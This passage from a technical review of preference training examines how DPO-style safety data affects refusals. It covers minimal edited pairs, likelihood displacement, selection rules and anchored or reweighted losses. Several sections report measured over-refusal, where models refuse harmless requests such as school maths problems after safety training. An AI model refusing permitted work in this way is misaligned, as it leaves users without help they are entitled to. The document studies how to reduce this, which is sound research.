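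This protection holds only on average. A tie that enters training once, with one random label, produces a step of almost full strength in a random direction. Over many ties these steps should roughly cancel, but random labels did not prevent the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Including each tie twice in the same batch, once with each label, would make the two steps cancel exactly at the start of training. Nobody has tested whether this would have prevented the loss.

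*Selective Tie Learning* also proposes using fewer ties, choosing those on which the trained model has the largest absolute margin. These ties reduce reliance on irrelevant features the most, because a tie on which the model is already indifferent changes nothing. By the same formula, they also produce the largest updates, so each one carries more risk of displacement, although there are fewer of them.

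In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added tied pairs to preference data without balancing the labels. They had a translation model produce 32 versions of each sentence and paired the two with the closest scores, always marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. Adding these pairs to the clear preferences made translations worse under DPO, and a similar test on summaries had the same result. The models also stayed closer to the reference model, which is some evidence against a large shift of probability. When they changed the loss to treat these pairs as ties and pull their margins towards zero, quality no longer dropped.

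### Direct tests of one-sentence edits

No study appears to have trained a model on safety answers that differ in a single sentence while tracking the probability of both completions. Related work pairs toxic with non-toxic text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained GPT-2 with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations, one written normally and one steered towards toxicity. The continuations in each pair follow the same prompt but may have no words in common. *CausalDetox* (2026) has a language model write a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase of the same sentence, so that the two differ mainly in toxicity. It uses these pairs to decide which parts of a model to alter, not as preference data.

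Two other studies support training on the part of an answer that matters. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) removes the internal features that distinguish toxic from harmless continuations, and reports that working token by token was critical for precise changes. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) deals with models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its method compares reasoning and answers separately, because a preference between whole responses may hide unsafe reasoning that leads to a safe answer. Neither study edits one response to produce the other.

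For factual errors, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) uses pairs that suit a minimal edit well. The model describes an image. The chosen completion is an accurate next sentence, and the rejected completion is an alternative that mentions something that isn't there. The method treats the description so far as part of the prompt and leaves it out of the loss, which by itself changes nothing because a shared opening cancels out of the DPO loss anyway. It should matter more that the pair ends with the sentence that differs, so there is no shared ending, which is the text most at risk in Yuan and colleagues' one-word analysis. A developer could likewise cut both paracetamol answers after the sentence about cold remedies. That would protect "Rest and plenty to drink will also help" from the direct effect of the contrast, though not the words that the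 two differing sentences share.

Human corrections of machine translations provide naturally occurring close pairs. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) treats each corrected translation as the chosen completion and the machine's version as the rejected one. In the English–Russian training data, 57 per cent of the translations had needed no correction. The two completions in these pairs are identical, so their gradients cancel under a purely contrastive loss and the pairs contribute nothing to training.

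| Training | English–German score | English–Russian score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |

The scores are automatic ratings of translation quality out of 100. IPO alone did well in German but poorly in Russian, where the untrained model often translated the instruction and ignored the text. Berger and colleagues explain that a preference loss can rank one unlikely sentence above another without making either likely. Close pairs refined a skill the model had already learned from supervised training, but could not replace that training. The weak Russian result is therefore not evidence that close pairs push both completions down, because the model was not producing anything like them to begin with.

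### Four kinds of similarity

These studies use "similar" for at least four properties. Two completions can be alike in wording, meaning, quality or the model's internal representation, and a pair can be close in one respect and far apart in another. The entries below were judged rather than measured.

| Pair | Wording | Meaning | Quality | Model's representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol warning and careless advice | Very close | Opposite on the main point | Far apart | Probably close |
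| Two refusals in different words | Often far apart | Close | Close | Probably close |
| Refusal and harmful answer | Far apart | Opposite | Far apart | Probably far apart |
| Two equally good answers on different lines | Far apart | May differ | Close | Uncertain |

CLAIR and VaPR aim for similar wording, MixDPO sorts pairs by quality, and tie training deliberately uses pairs of equal quality. "No" and "Never" are close in meaning but not in wording. In Razin and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, similarity in the model's representation predicted displacement better than similar wording did.

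A developer who confuses these properties may choose the wrong remedy. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* calls pairs noisy when the model treats their completions as similar, on the grounds that such pairs carry a weak or ambiguous preference. The preference is weak or ambiguous between two polite refusals but not in the paracetamol pair, which a filter for noisy pairs might still discard.

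## Choosing refusal data that keeps safe help available

A minimal pair shows a model how a safe answer differs from an unsafe answer to the same question. To learn which questions to answer, the model also needs examples of similar prompts that call for different responses. Many refusal datasets contain no such examples, so a model trained on them can refuse harmless requests even if the developer edited every completion carefully.

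### Contrast between completions and contrast between prompts

Completion-side contrast teaches a model what to say by comparing two completions of one prompt, as in the paracetamol pair. Prompt-side contrast teaches it when to refuse by pairing a harmful prompt with a benign one that resembles it, each with its own appropriate response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that shares the verb "kill" with questions about violence.

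Each term of the DPO loss compares two completions of a single prompt, so prompt-side contrast can enter only through separate pairs. Suppose one pair ranks a refusal above an answer for a harmful prompt *h*, and another ranks an answer above a refusal for a similar benign prompt *b*. Write *r* for the gradient of a refusal and *a* for that of an answer. At the start of training, the two pairs together change the parameters by

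$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\left[(r_h - a_h) - (r_b - a_b)\right]$$

If the network treated the two prompts and their answers identically, the two differences would be equal and the step would be zero. The part of the step that does not cancel depends on how the harmful case differs from the benign one, which is what the developer wants the model to learn. A benign prompt on an unrelated subject has quite different gradients, so it cancels little of the push towards refusal. This is an inference from the single-step formula, and no experiment has measured the cancellation on safety data.

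When every chosen completion is a refusal, nothing in the dataset counteracts the push toward refusing. A model that refused every request would do well on such a dataset, because it contains no examples in which safe help is preferred to a refusal.

### Benign prompts built from refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how far refusal spreads in this way. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts while keeping everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a question about opening one legally. They call the remaining harmless wording a "refusal trigger". An "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which rarely refuses anything, initially declined 3.6 per cent of these harmless prompts. After supervised fine-tuning only on refusals of harmful prompts, it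 declined all the harmless ones.

Developers often mix in ordinary instructions to prevent this. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 benign examples built from the triggers. The table shows the results for the same Llama model as percentages.

| Test | Before safety training | With generic examples | With trigger-matched examples |
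|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refusals of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refusals of harmless but alarming prompts (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Compliance with harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

After training on the generic examples, the model refused nearly all the mathematics problems, although they have nothing to do with safety. The matched examples almost eliminated those refusals and reduced the others, but the model complied somewhat more often with harmful prompts. According to the paper's text, refusals fell below their level before safety training, but its figures show this in only two of twenty comparisons across models and training methods.

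The two benign datasets differ in size, source and resemblance to the harmful prompts. In a further test that helps separate these factors, Xue and colleagues rewrote the triggers to remove some of the original objects or actions, then used the rewritten prompts as the benign data. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21 per cent to 55 per cent with one element missing and to 60 per cent with heavier rewriting, about as high as with Alpaca. Resemblance to the harmful prompts therefore seems to matter more than the number of benign examples. All these rates come from a search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a vague evasion would count as an answer.

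### A contrastive stage before refusal training

Lu and colleagues use gradients to explain how refusal spreads. Training a model to refuse one prompt makes it more likely to refuse another, roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts' gradients are. In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, the gradients of toxic prompts and those of harmless prompts that seem toxic remained highly similar to each other throughout fine-tuning.

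The proposed remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before refusal training. It uses 250 seemingly toxic prompts and 500 toxic ones, without any completions. A contrastive loss on a middle layer draws together the internal representations of prompts from the same group and pushes the two groups apart, while the later layers stay frozen. The usual supervised fine-tuning follows, on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals.

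The seemingly toxic prompts came from XSTest, a test suite for over-refusal, so results on other test sets are more informative. The first three rows of the table give results on one of these, OR-Bench, and the last three give averages over five sets of harmful prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model and measure | Ordinary refusal training | Seemingly toxic prompts added to the training data | Contrastive refinement first |
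|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmless prompts answered | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless prompts answered | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmless prompts answered | 59 | 59 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safe responses to toxic prompts | 72 | 77 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safe responses to toxic prompts | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, safe responses to toxic prompts | 93 | 91 | 91 |

Simply adding seemingly toxic prompts from XSTest to the training data helped only one of the three models on OR-Bench. These 250 prompts made up about one in 85 of the more than 21,000 training examples, whereas the 248 trigger-matched examples that succeeded were the only benign data in their mixture. The XSTest prompts also had no particular connection with the toxic prompts in the training set. Dilution, a poorer match or both could explain the weak effect, and a developer who adds benign lookalikes should probably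 give them more weight than their number alone would.

Contrastive refinement also has drawbacks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45 to 39 per cent, and a judge model rated the refined model's answers above the ordinary version's in only 46 per cent of comparisons.

Separating prompts works when one should be answered and the other should not. But many questions about chemicals, drugs or computer security should be answered only up to a certain level of detail, and the model has to learn that limit from different completions of the same prompt.

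### Four answers to a question about bleach

Suppose someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix with bleach. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but someone could misuse a detailed enough answer, which makes the question dual-use. The table gives four possible completions, with a label in place of the unsafe one.

| Completion | Text |
|---|---|
| Unsafe detail | [Practical instructions for producing a toxic gas on purpose] |
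| Flat refusal | I can't help with questions about dangerous chemicals. |
| Vague evasion | Cleaning products can be harmful, so always take care with them. |
| Safe help | Never mix bleach with ammonia or with acids such as vinegar and limescale remover, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. Use one product at a time and rinse it away before using another. |

These four completions allow six pairings, and most of them teach something other than the intended distinction.

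| Chosen over rejected | What the pair teaches | What it leaves out of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Safe help over unsafe detail | Answer, but without the dangerous part | Refusal and evasion |
| Safe help over flat refusal | Answer this question | Unsafe detail and evasion |
| Safe help over vague evasion | Be specific | Unsafe detail and refusal |
| Flat refusal over unsafe detail | Refuse this question | Evasion and safe help |
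| Vague evasion over unsafe detail | Say as little as possible | Refusal and safe help |
| Flat refusal and vague evasion, in either order | Nothing useful | Unsafe detail and safe help |

Only a pair that prefers safe help to unsafe detail teaches the model where the safe part of the answer stops. But the loss on this pair does not depend on how probable refusal and evasion are, so a model that already refuses the question 30 per cent of the time may go on doing so. A pair that prefers flat refusal to unsafe detail is right when the user has announced a plan to poison a neighbour, but for the bleach question it rewards a response that leaves the user at risk of an accident.

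Pairs that rank safe help above refusal or evasion fill the gap, but on their own they might also make unsafe detail more likely, because they teach the model to give specific answers and unsafe detail is a specific answer too. A dataset for such questions should therefore rank safe help above refusal, evasion and unsafe detail.

If a developer creates the unsafe completion by inserting one dangerous sentence into the safe one, filtering by CHES score might discard that pair, as it might discard the paracetamol pair. The filter would probably keep pairs that prefer safe help to a flat refusal, which would shift the dataset towards answering.

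### Selection rules for preference pairs

Developers rarely write four completions by hand. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) proposes NEST, a method that selects pairs from the model's own output. The model writes 50 responses to each prompt, a reward model scores their helpfulness, and a cost model scores their harmfulness. The chosen completion is the safe response with the best combination of the two scores, so a curt refusal ranks low.

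If any response in the sample is unsafe, NEST uses the most harmful one as the rejected completion. If all are safe but some are unhelpful, it rejects an unhelpful one, and if all are safe and helpful, it rejects the one with the lowest combined score. For the bleach question, the chosen completion would be safe help. The rejected one would often be a refusal or an evasion, since a model asked about cleaning products should seldom write anything dangerous. But if even one of the 50 responses were unsafe, it would be rejected instead, and the pair would not train the model against refusing this prompt.

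Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train three models on about 10,000 prompts, either with NEST pairs or with the dataset's own safe and unsafe pairs. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Alpaca-7B gave harmful responses 58.1 per cent of the time with NEST and 66.3 per cent without it. Vicuna-7B's rates were 3.5 and 7.6 per cent, and Mistral-7B's were near zero with both kinds of pairs. They also wanted safety to last through later training, but the gains there were small. After further fine-tuning on benign instructions, Mistral-7B's rate rose to 71.3 per cent with NEST and 75.4 per cent without it.

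A separate comparison on Alpaca-7B casts doubt on how much the joint score contributes. Choosing a safe response at random gave 11.9 per cent harmful responses after DPO and 61.0 per cent after further fine-tuning, against 13.3 and 60.8 per cent for NEST. Choosing the safe response to which the original model gave the highest probability resulted in 58.6 per cent after further fine-tuning, slightly better than either. NEST also skips any prompt for which none of the 50 responses is safe. This excluded 34 per cent of prompts for Alpaca-7B, so the model got no training on the requests it handled worst.

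The evidence that NEST preserves safe help is weaker still. After supervised fine-tuning with NEST, the model refused 9.6 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 9.2 per cent after training on fixed refusals. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test on the DPO version, the only one that can train the model against an unhelpful response.

Natural wording may also affect displacement. In the output layer of Llama-3-8B, the gradient norm was 58.6 for a fixed refusal and 7.3 for a safe response written for the particular prompt. Both completions are more likely to lose probability when the rejected one has the larger gradient, so replacing stock refusals with natural responses could make this joint fall more likely, unless the rejected completion is equally natural. Zhang and colleagues did not report the probabilities needed to check this.

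There is still good reason to avoid training on refusals that the model is unlikely to produce. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report*, training on human-written refusals made the model forget earlier skills, but training on refusals it wrote itself, guided by a system prompt, did not.

SafeDPO, as *Suan* (2026) describes it, repairs existing datasets with a simpler set of rules. It reverses a pair if the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, these rules would have removed the pairs of two harmful answers but kept the pairs of two refusals. Reversing pairs can also train the model poorly if the dataset ranked answers by helpfulness. For example, if an answer with unsafe detail originally ranked above a flat refusal of the bleach question, reversing the pair would train the model to refuse.

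Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, publish the selection rules for a family of open Japanese models. The model writes four responses to each prompt, a judge model scores them, and the best and worst form a pair if they pass these thresholds:

| | Helpfulness data | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Best response must score | More than 6 | More than 3 |
| Minimum gap between best and worst | 2 | 1 |
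| Maximum ratio of lengths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Requiring a minimum top score avoids a weakness of Razin and colleagues' data, in which the preferred answer could itself be harmful. Requiring a minimum gap removes ties, including two refusals with the same score. An edited pair like the paracetamol one would pass easily, because its completions differ greatly in quality and are almost the same length.

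For the bleach question, the safe help is more than four times as long as the flat refusal, so the cap on length would exclude that pair. It would also exclude the pair that prefers safe help to vague evasion. The cap is meant to stop the model from learning to prefer long answers, but it can also remove the pairs that discourage over-refusal. A developer could keep the cap and still include such pairs by adding an explanation to the refusal so that it is about as long as the safe help.

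Ties for the highest score are another weakness, because Liu and colleagues choose among the tied responses at random. If the safety judge gave full marks to both safe help and a polite refusal, the refusal could become the chosen completion. The rules' effect on refusals is unknown, because safety pairs made up only 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs (0.8 per cent) for the smaller model and there is no comparison run without the rules.

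### Rewarding the content of the answer

For GPT-5, OpenAI built the preference for safe help into a reward instead of a set of pairs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. OpenAI's earlier models learned to sort prompts into those to answer and those to refuse, so small changes in wording could determine whether a model answered. For example, the reasoning model o3 gave full technical details on igniting fireworks from a distance when the question sounded neutral, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

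Safe-completion training begins with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows. One reward model scores how well a response complies with the safety policy, *s*, and another scores how helpful it is, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

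$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Unsafe detail about bleach would have a safety score of zero and so a reward of zero, however useful it was. Suppose the other three completions all have a safety score of 1, with helpfulness scores of 0.1 for the flat refusal, 0.2 for the vague evasion and 0.9 for safe help. Their rewards then equal their helpfulness scores, so the single formula ranks safe help highest.

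Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses 9 percentage points more often than o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on dual-use prompts, and over one point more helpful on a four-point scale when the user's intent was malicious. These helpfulness averages leave out unsafe responses, so they cover a somewhat different set of responses for each model.

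People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions about the two smaller versions. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion version's responses safe, and 87 per cent of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30 per cent. On 620 prompts about biological risks, where over-refusal would hinder legitimate research, the two versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful.

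This is good evidence for judging an answer's content when a question is dual-use. It is only indirect evidence about preference pairs, because the training scored responses one at a time rather than in pairs.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, changed how a model reasons before it answers. They found that safety-trained models seldom explore a harmful reading of a prompt, and that when their reasoning does turn harmful, the answer tends to be harmful too. On harmful prompts, their method therefore rewards the reasoning for exploring harmful content, up to a limit, and the final answer for being safe. Half the training prompts are harmless, and on these the method rewards helpfulness. One in ten of the harmless prompts comes from OR-Bench, which provides some prompt-side contrast.

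The rewards have to apply to separate parts of the response. When Kim and Kumar gave the sum of both rewards to the whole response, the reasoning became steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. With separate rewards, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with compliance on harmless prompts. Training on the same data with a reward for the answer alone gave 0.892, so better coverage of benign prompts does not explain the difference.

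The combined score is a lenient test of over-refusal. It is the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares), so a model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would still score 0.71. The answer reward on harmful prompts also measures only safety, so a flat refusal can earn the maximum reward, whereas OpenAI's formula would give a higher reward to a refusal that offers something useful.

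### Over-refusal from missing data and from displacement

The trigger and contrastive-refinement studies show that over-refusal can occur without likelihood displacement. Their supervised fine-tuning had no rejected completions, so no step lowered the likelihood of one completion to widen a margin. Missing or badly matched benign examples were enough to make a model refuse almost everything. With DPO, displacement could also cause over-refusal, even when the data include safe help. Suppose a model's responses to the bleach question change as follows.

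| Completion | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe detail | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Flat refusal | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Vague evasion | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Safe help | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Poor coverage or displacement could explain these figures. With poor coverage, the training data might contain many refusals of requests for chemical weapons but no harmless questions about chemicals, so the model learned to refuse those questions too. With displacement, the data might contain this same question, with safe help chosen over unsafe detail. Safe help was four times as likely as unsafe detail before training and is 25 times as likely afterwards, so the margin has grown from 1.39 to 3.22 and the loss has fallen, even though the model now gives safe help less often.

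If coverage is the cause, the developer should add benign prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, with safe help as the chosen completion. Protecting the existing chosen completions would not be enough, because they are all refusals. If displacement is the cause, the data already includes safe help, and adding more pairs of the same form could lower its probability further. The developer should instead raise that probability directly, for instance with a supervised term in the loss, or take smaller training steps. *Suan* attributes displacement to the form of the loss gradients, which better coverage does not change. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), earlier work found that DPO depends strongly on the supervised fine-tuning that precedes it, so the developer may need to teach safe help more thoroughly before DPO begins.

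To tell the causes apart, a developer can first check whether the dataset contains similar benign prompts with safe help as the chosen completion. If it does, the developer can then check whether those completions lost probability. The developer can also fine-tune a copy of the original model on the chosen completions alone. If the copy refuses just as many harmless requests, the rejected completions are not needed to explain the problem.

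Both causes can operate in one run, and published results rarely show which did. In Zbib and colleagues' experiment, Llama refused more benign prompts after DPO even though the training data included examples of safe help. The benign prompts in that data may have been too unlike the harmful ones, or the helpful completions may have lost probability during DPO. Telling these explanations apart would require the log-probabilities of the helpful completions.

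## Loss functions that protect the chosen completion

If the training data already contains safe help and DPO still makes it less likely, the developer can change the loss. Some alternatives directly raise the probability of the chosen completion, or lower that of the rejected one less than DPO does. Others train on only part of the text, or penalize divergence from the reference model differently.

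### Separate weights for the two completions

In their work on gradient entanglement, Yuan and colleagues show that many preference losses take the same kind of step as DPO but weight the two gradients separately:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(w^+ g^+ - w^- g^-)$$

DPO sets *w⁺* equal to *w⁻*. When the inner product of the gradients is positive, the chosen completion rises and the rejected one falls only if

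$$\frac{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle}{\lVert g^+\rVert^2} < \frac{w^+}{w^-} < \frac{\lVert g^-\rVert^2}{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle}$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the "disentanglement band" in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. In the earlier example, with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, it runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both completions become less likely. At a ratio of 1.5, the chosen completion becomes more likely and the unsafe one less likely, as intended. A loss that favours the chosen completion too strongly, such as one with a ratio of 2, also makes the unsafe one more likely.

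For minimal pairs, the band of workable weights is narrow. The top of the band equals the bottom divided by the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At a cosine of 0.8 the top is 56 per cent higher than the bottom, but at 0.99 it is only 2 per cent higher. A fixed weight that works for one near-identical pair will therefore often fall outside the band for another.

### Nine losses on one summarization dataset

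Yuan and colleagues trained models with nine losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with a better and a worse summary of each. They tracked the log-probabilities of both summaries on evaluation pairs.

| Loss | Main difference from DPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Both fall, the rejected one further |
| R-DPO | Adjusts the margin for length | Both fall, the rejected one further |
| SimPO, IPO | Use the average log-probability per token | Both averages fall |
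| SPPO | Sets a separate target for each completion | Chosen rises, rejected falls |
| CPO, DPOP, RRHF, SLiC-HF | Reward the likelihood of the chosen completion | Chosen rises |

SPPO sets a large positive target for the chosen log-probability and an equally large negative one for the rejected log-probability. Since log-probabilities are never positive, the chosen completion starts further from its target and gets the stronger push. SimPO weights the two completions in inverse proportion to their lengths. This can help when the lengths differ greatly, but the two paracetamol answers are almost equally long, so SimPO would treat them much as DPO does.

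The comparison shows that the form of the loss can determine whether the chosen completion's probability rises or falls. It does not show which loss produces the best summaries, because these runs tracked only probabilities. The runs also used ordinary preference pairs of summaries rather than edited ones.

### An added likelihood term

The simplest protection adds a supervised term to the preference loss:

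$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The term adds λ to the chosen completion's weight and does not change that of the rejected one. In Razin and colleagues' refusal training, a term of this kind prevented the decline in refusals.

The right strength for the added term is hard to set because DPO's weight on each completion shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, that weight starts at 0.05, so λ = 0.025 gives a ratio of 1.5, in the middle of the example's band. Once the margin has grown by about 22, the weight is down to 0.01 and the ratio is 3.5. If the gradients had stayed the same, the probabilities of both completions would now be rising. Gradients change during training, but a developer who adds this term should check that the probabilities of unsafe completions keep falling.

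DPOP reduces this risk by applying its extra term only while the chosen completion is less likely than under the reference model. The term is inside the logistic function, so its gradient shrinks along with DPO's. The ratio of the chosen completion's weight to the rejected completion's is 1 + λ/β while the chosen completion is below its reference probability, and returns to 1 once it reaches that probability again.

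### Anchored losses

Let *r⁺* and *r⁻* be β times the change in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities since training began. The two anchored losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared with DPO are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

Unlike the DPO loss, the APO-zero loss generally changes when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount, but it does not remove gradient entanglement. Each completion's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(*r*)(1 − σ(*r*)), which is largest when *r* is zero. The two weights are equal at the start of training, so the first step has the same direction as DPO's and half its size. If DPO's first step would lower the probability of both completions, so would APO-zero's.

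DPO and APO-zero differ once the completions' probabilities have changed. Suppose *r⁺* has reached −0.5 and *r⁻* has reached −2. APO-zero's weights on the chosen and rejected completions are then proportional to 0.235 and 0.105, a ratio of 2.2, while DPO's ratio is still 1. APO-zero begins to raise the chosen completion's probability again. This explains why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw DPO follow APO-zero early in training and then drift towards lower probabilities.

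The upward pull on the chosen completion is weak if its log-probability has already fallen far. With β = 0.1, a fall of 60 gives *r⁺* = −6, which leaves the pull with 1 per cent of its original weight. A supervised term with a fixed λ would keep its full weight.

APO-down is designed to lower both completions. At first it pushes down only the rejected completion, but as the gap between the two widens, it also pushes down the chosen one. When *r⁺* is −0.5 and *r⁻* is −2, for instance, the direct push on the chosen completion is downward. This makes sense when the model's usual answers are better than both completions in the pair. For example, a model may usually explain how to clean safely with bleach, while the training pair ranks a curt refusal above dangerous instructions. Making both less likely leaves more probability for the explanation.

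But APO-down does not control which response gains that probability. Both completions in the paracetamol pair share most of their text with a good answer, so making them less likely could also make that answer less likely, and a reworded version of the careless advice could become more likely.

### Reweighting the gradients

Yuan and colleagues also propose dividing each gradient by its own norm:

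$$\Delta\theta = C\left(\frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+\rVert} - \frac{g^-}{\lVert g^-\rVert}\right)$$

This puts the ratio of weights at the centre of the band for every pair. In the example, the chosen completion rises by 0.33*C* and the rejected one falls by 0.5*C*, whereas DPO lowers both. Chen, Wu and colleagues also rescale by gradient norms. The method suits minimal pairs because it adapts to a band that may be only 2 per cent wide. However, it requires a separate gradient for each completion, while DPO needs only the gradient of the combined loss. The gain is also small, because the chosen completion's rise is proportional to one minus the cosine. With the same gradient norms, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 gains a twentieth as much as one with a cosine of 0.8.

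A cheaper option is to reduce the rejected completion's weight by a factor that the developer chooses. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected term by a number *f* between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

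The ratio of weights at any step is 1/*f*, but the margin is smaller. The example shows this trade-off, with changes given in multiples of the step size.

| *f* | Chosen completion | Rejected completion | Growth in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1.0 | −4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | +0.5 | −1.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |

Yang and colleagues prove that the method helps the chosen completion, compared with DPO, when the inner product of the gradients is positive. Llama 3-8B had a positive inner product for 71.4 per cent of the UltraFeedback test pairs. For most of the other pairs, a smaller *f* would slow the chosen completion's rise, so a single value of *f* for the whole dataset is a compromise.

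They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded out of 10 by a language model. The table shows some of the settings.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, *f* = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
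| DPO-Shift, *f* rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

The strongest protection gave the lowest scores. Of ten fixed values, three beat DPO for Llama and none did for Qwen, although some gradual schedules helped Qwen. At *f* = 0.95, DPO-Shift made the chosen answers more likely, but neither model beat DPO on MT-Bench. Perplexity on the chosen test answers, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 4.5 with DPO-Shift and 19.0 with DPO. Yang and colleagues report better win rates for values near 1. However, their judge was given the dataset's reference answer and partly graded closeness to it, so the test favours a method that makes the chosen answers more likely.

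*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the factor on the rejected term from pair to pair. The method is for models that answer questions about images, and it sets a target margin proportional to the combined length of the two completions. Until a pair reaches its target, training is the same as DPO. After that, the factor shrinks. For example, if the target is 2, *r⁺* is −1 and *r⁻* is −4, the factor is 0.75.

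Huang and colleagues designed the method partly because pairs of image descriptions share many correct words, which DPO can suppress along with the errors. But a length-based target may work poorly for one-sentence edits. Two long answers that differ in one sentence get a high target because of the text they share, so the factor begins to protect the chosen completion only after a long period of ordinary DPO, which may already have suppressed it.

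### Training on the tokens that differ

All these weights apply to a whole completion, but the one-word analysis of Yuan and colleagues locates much of the loss in text that both completions share. They therefore also propose contrasting only selected tokens. In simplified form, with β omitted, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\sum_i m_i^+ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)} - \sum_i m_i^- \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right) + \lambda \sum_i (m_i^+ + m_i^-)$$

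Each *m* is 1 if the token is included and 0 otherwise, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and the text before it. The last term penalizes every included token, so the mask should keep only tokens that widen the margin enough to outweigh the penalty.

With a minimal pair, the mask doesn't have to be learned, because comparing the two texts shows where they differ. In the one-word example with 70 shared tokens after the difference, DPO lowers the chosen completion's log-probability by 0.7, while training on the differing word alone raises it by 0.7. The margin grows by 3.4 with DPO and by 2.0 with single-word training, but DPO's extra 1.4 comes entirely from making shared text less likely.

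A learned mask might include the wrong tokens for the same reason. In the earlier example, both paracetamol answers contain the same sentence about liver damage, and one DPO step lowers the log-probability of a token in that sentence by 0.4 in the chosen answer and by 0.72 in the rejected one. The margin grows by 0.32, so minimizing the loss favors including the token in the mask, even though training then lowers its probability in the chosen answer. Fixing the mask in advance avoids this problem.

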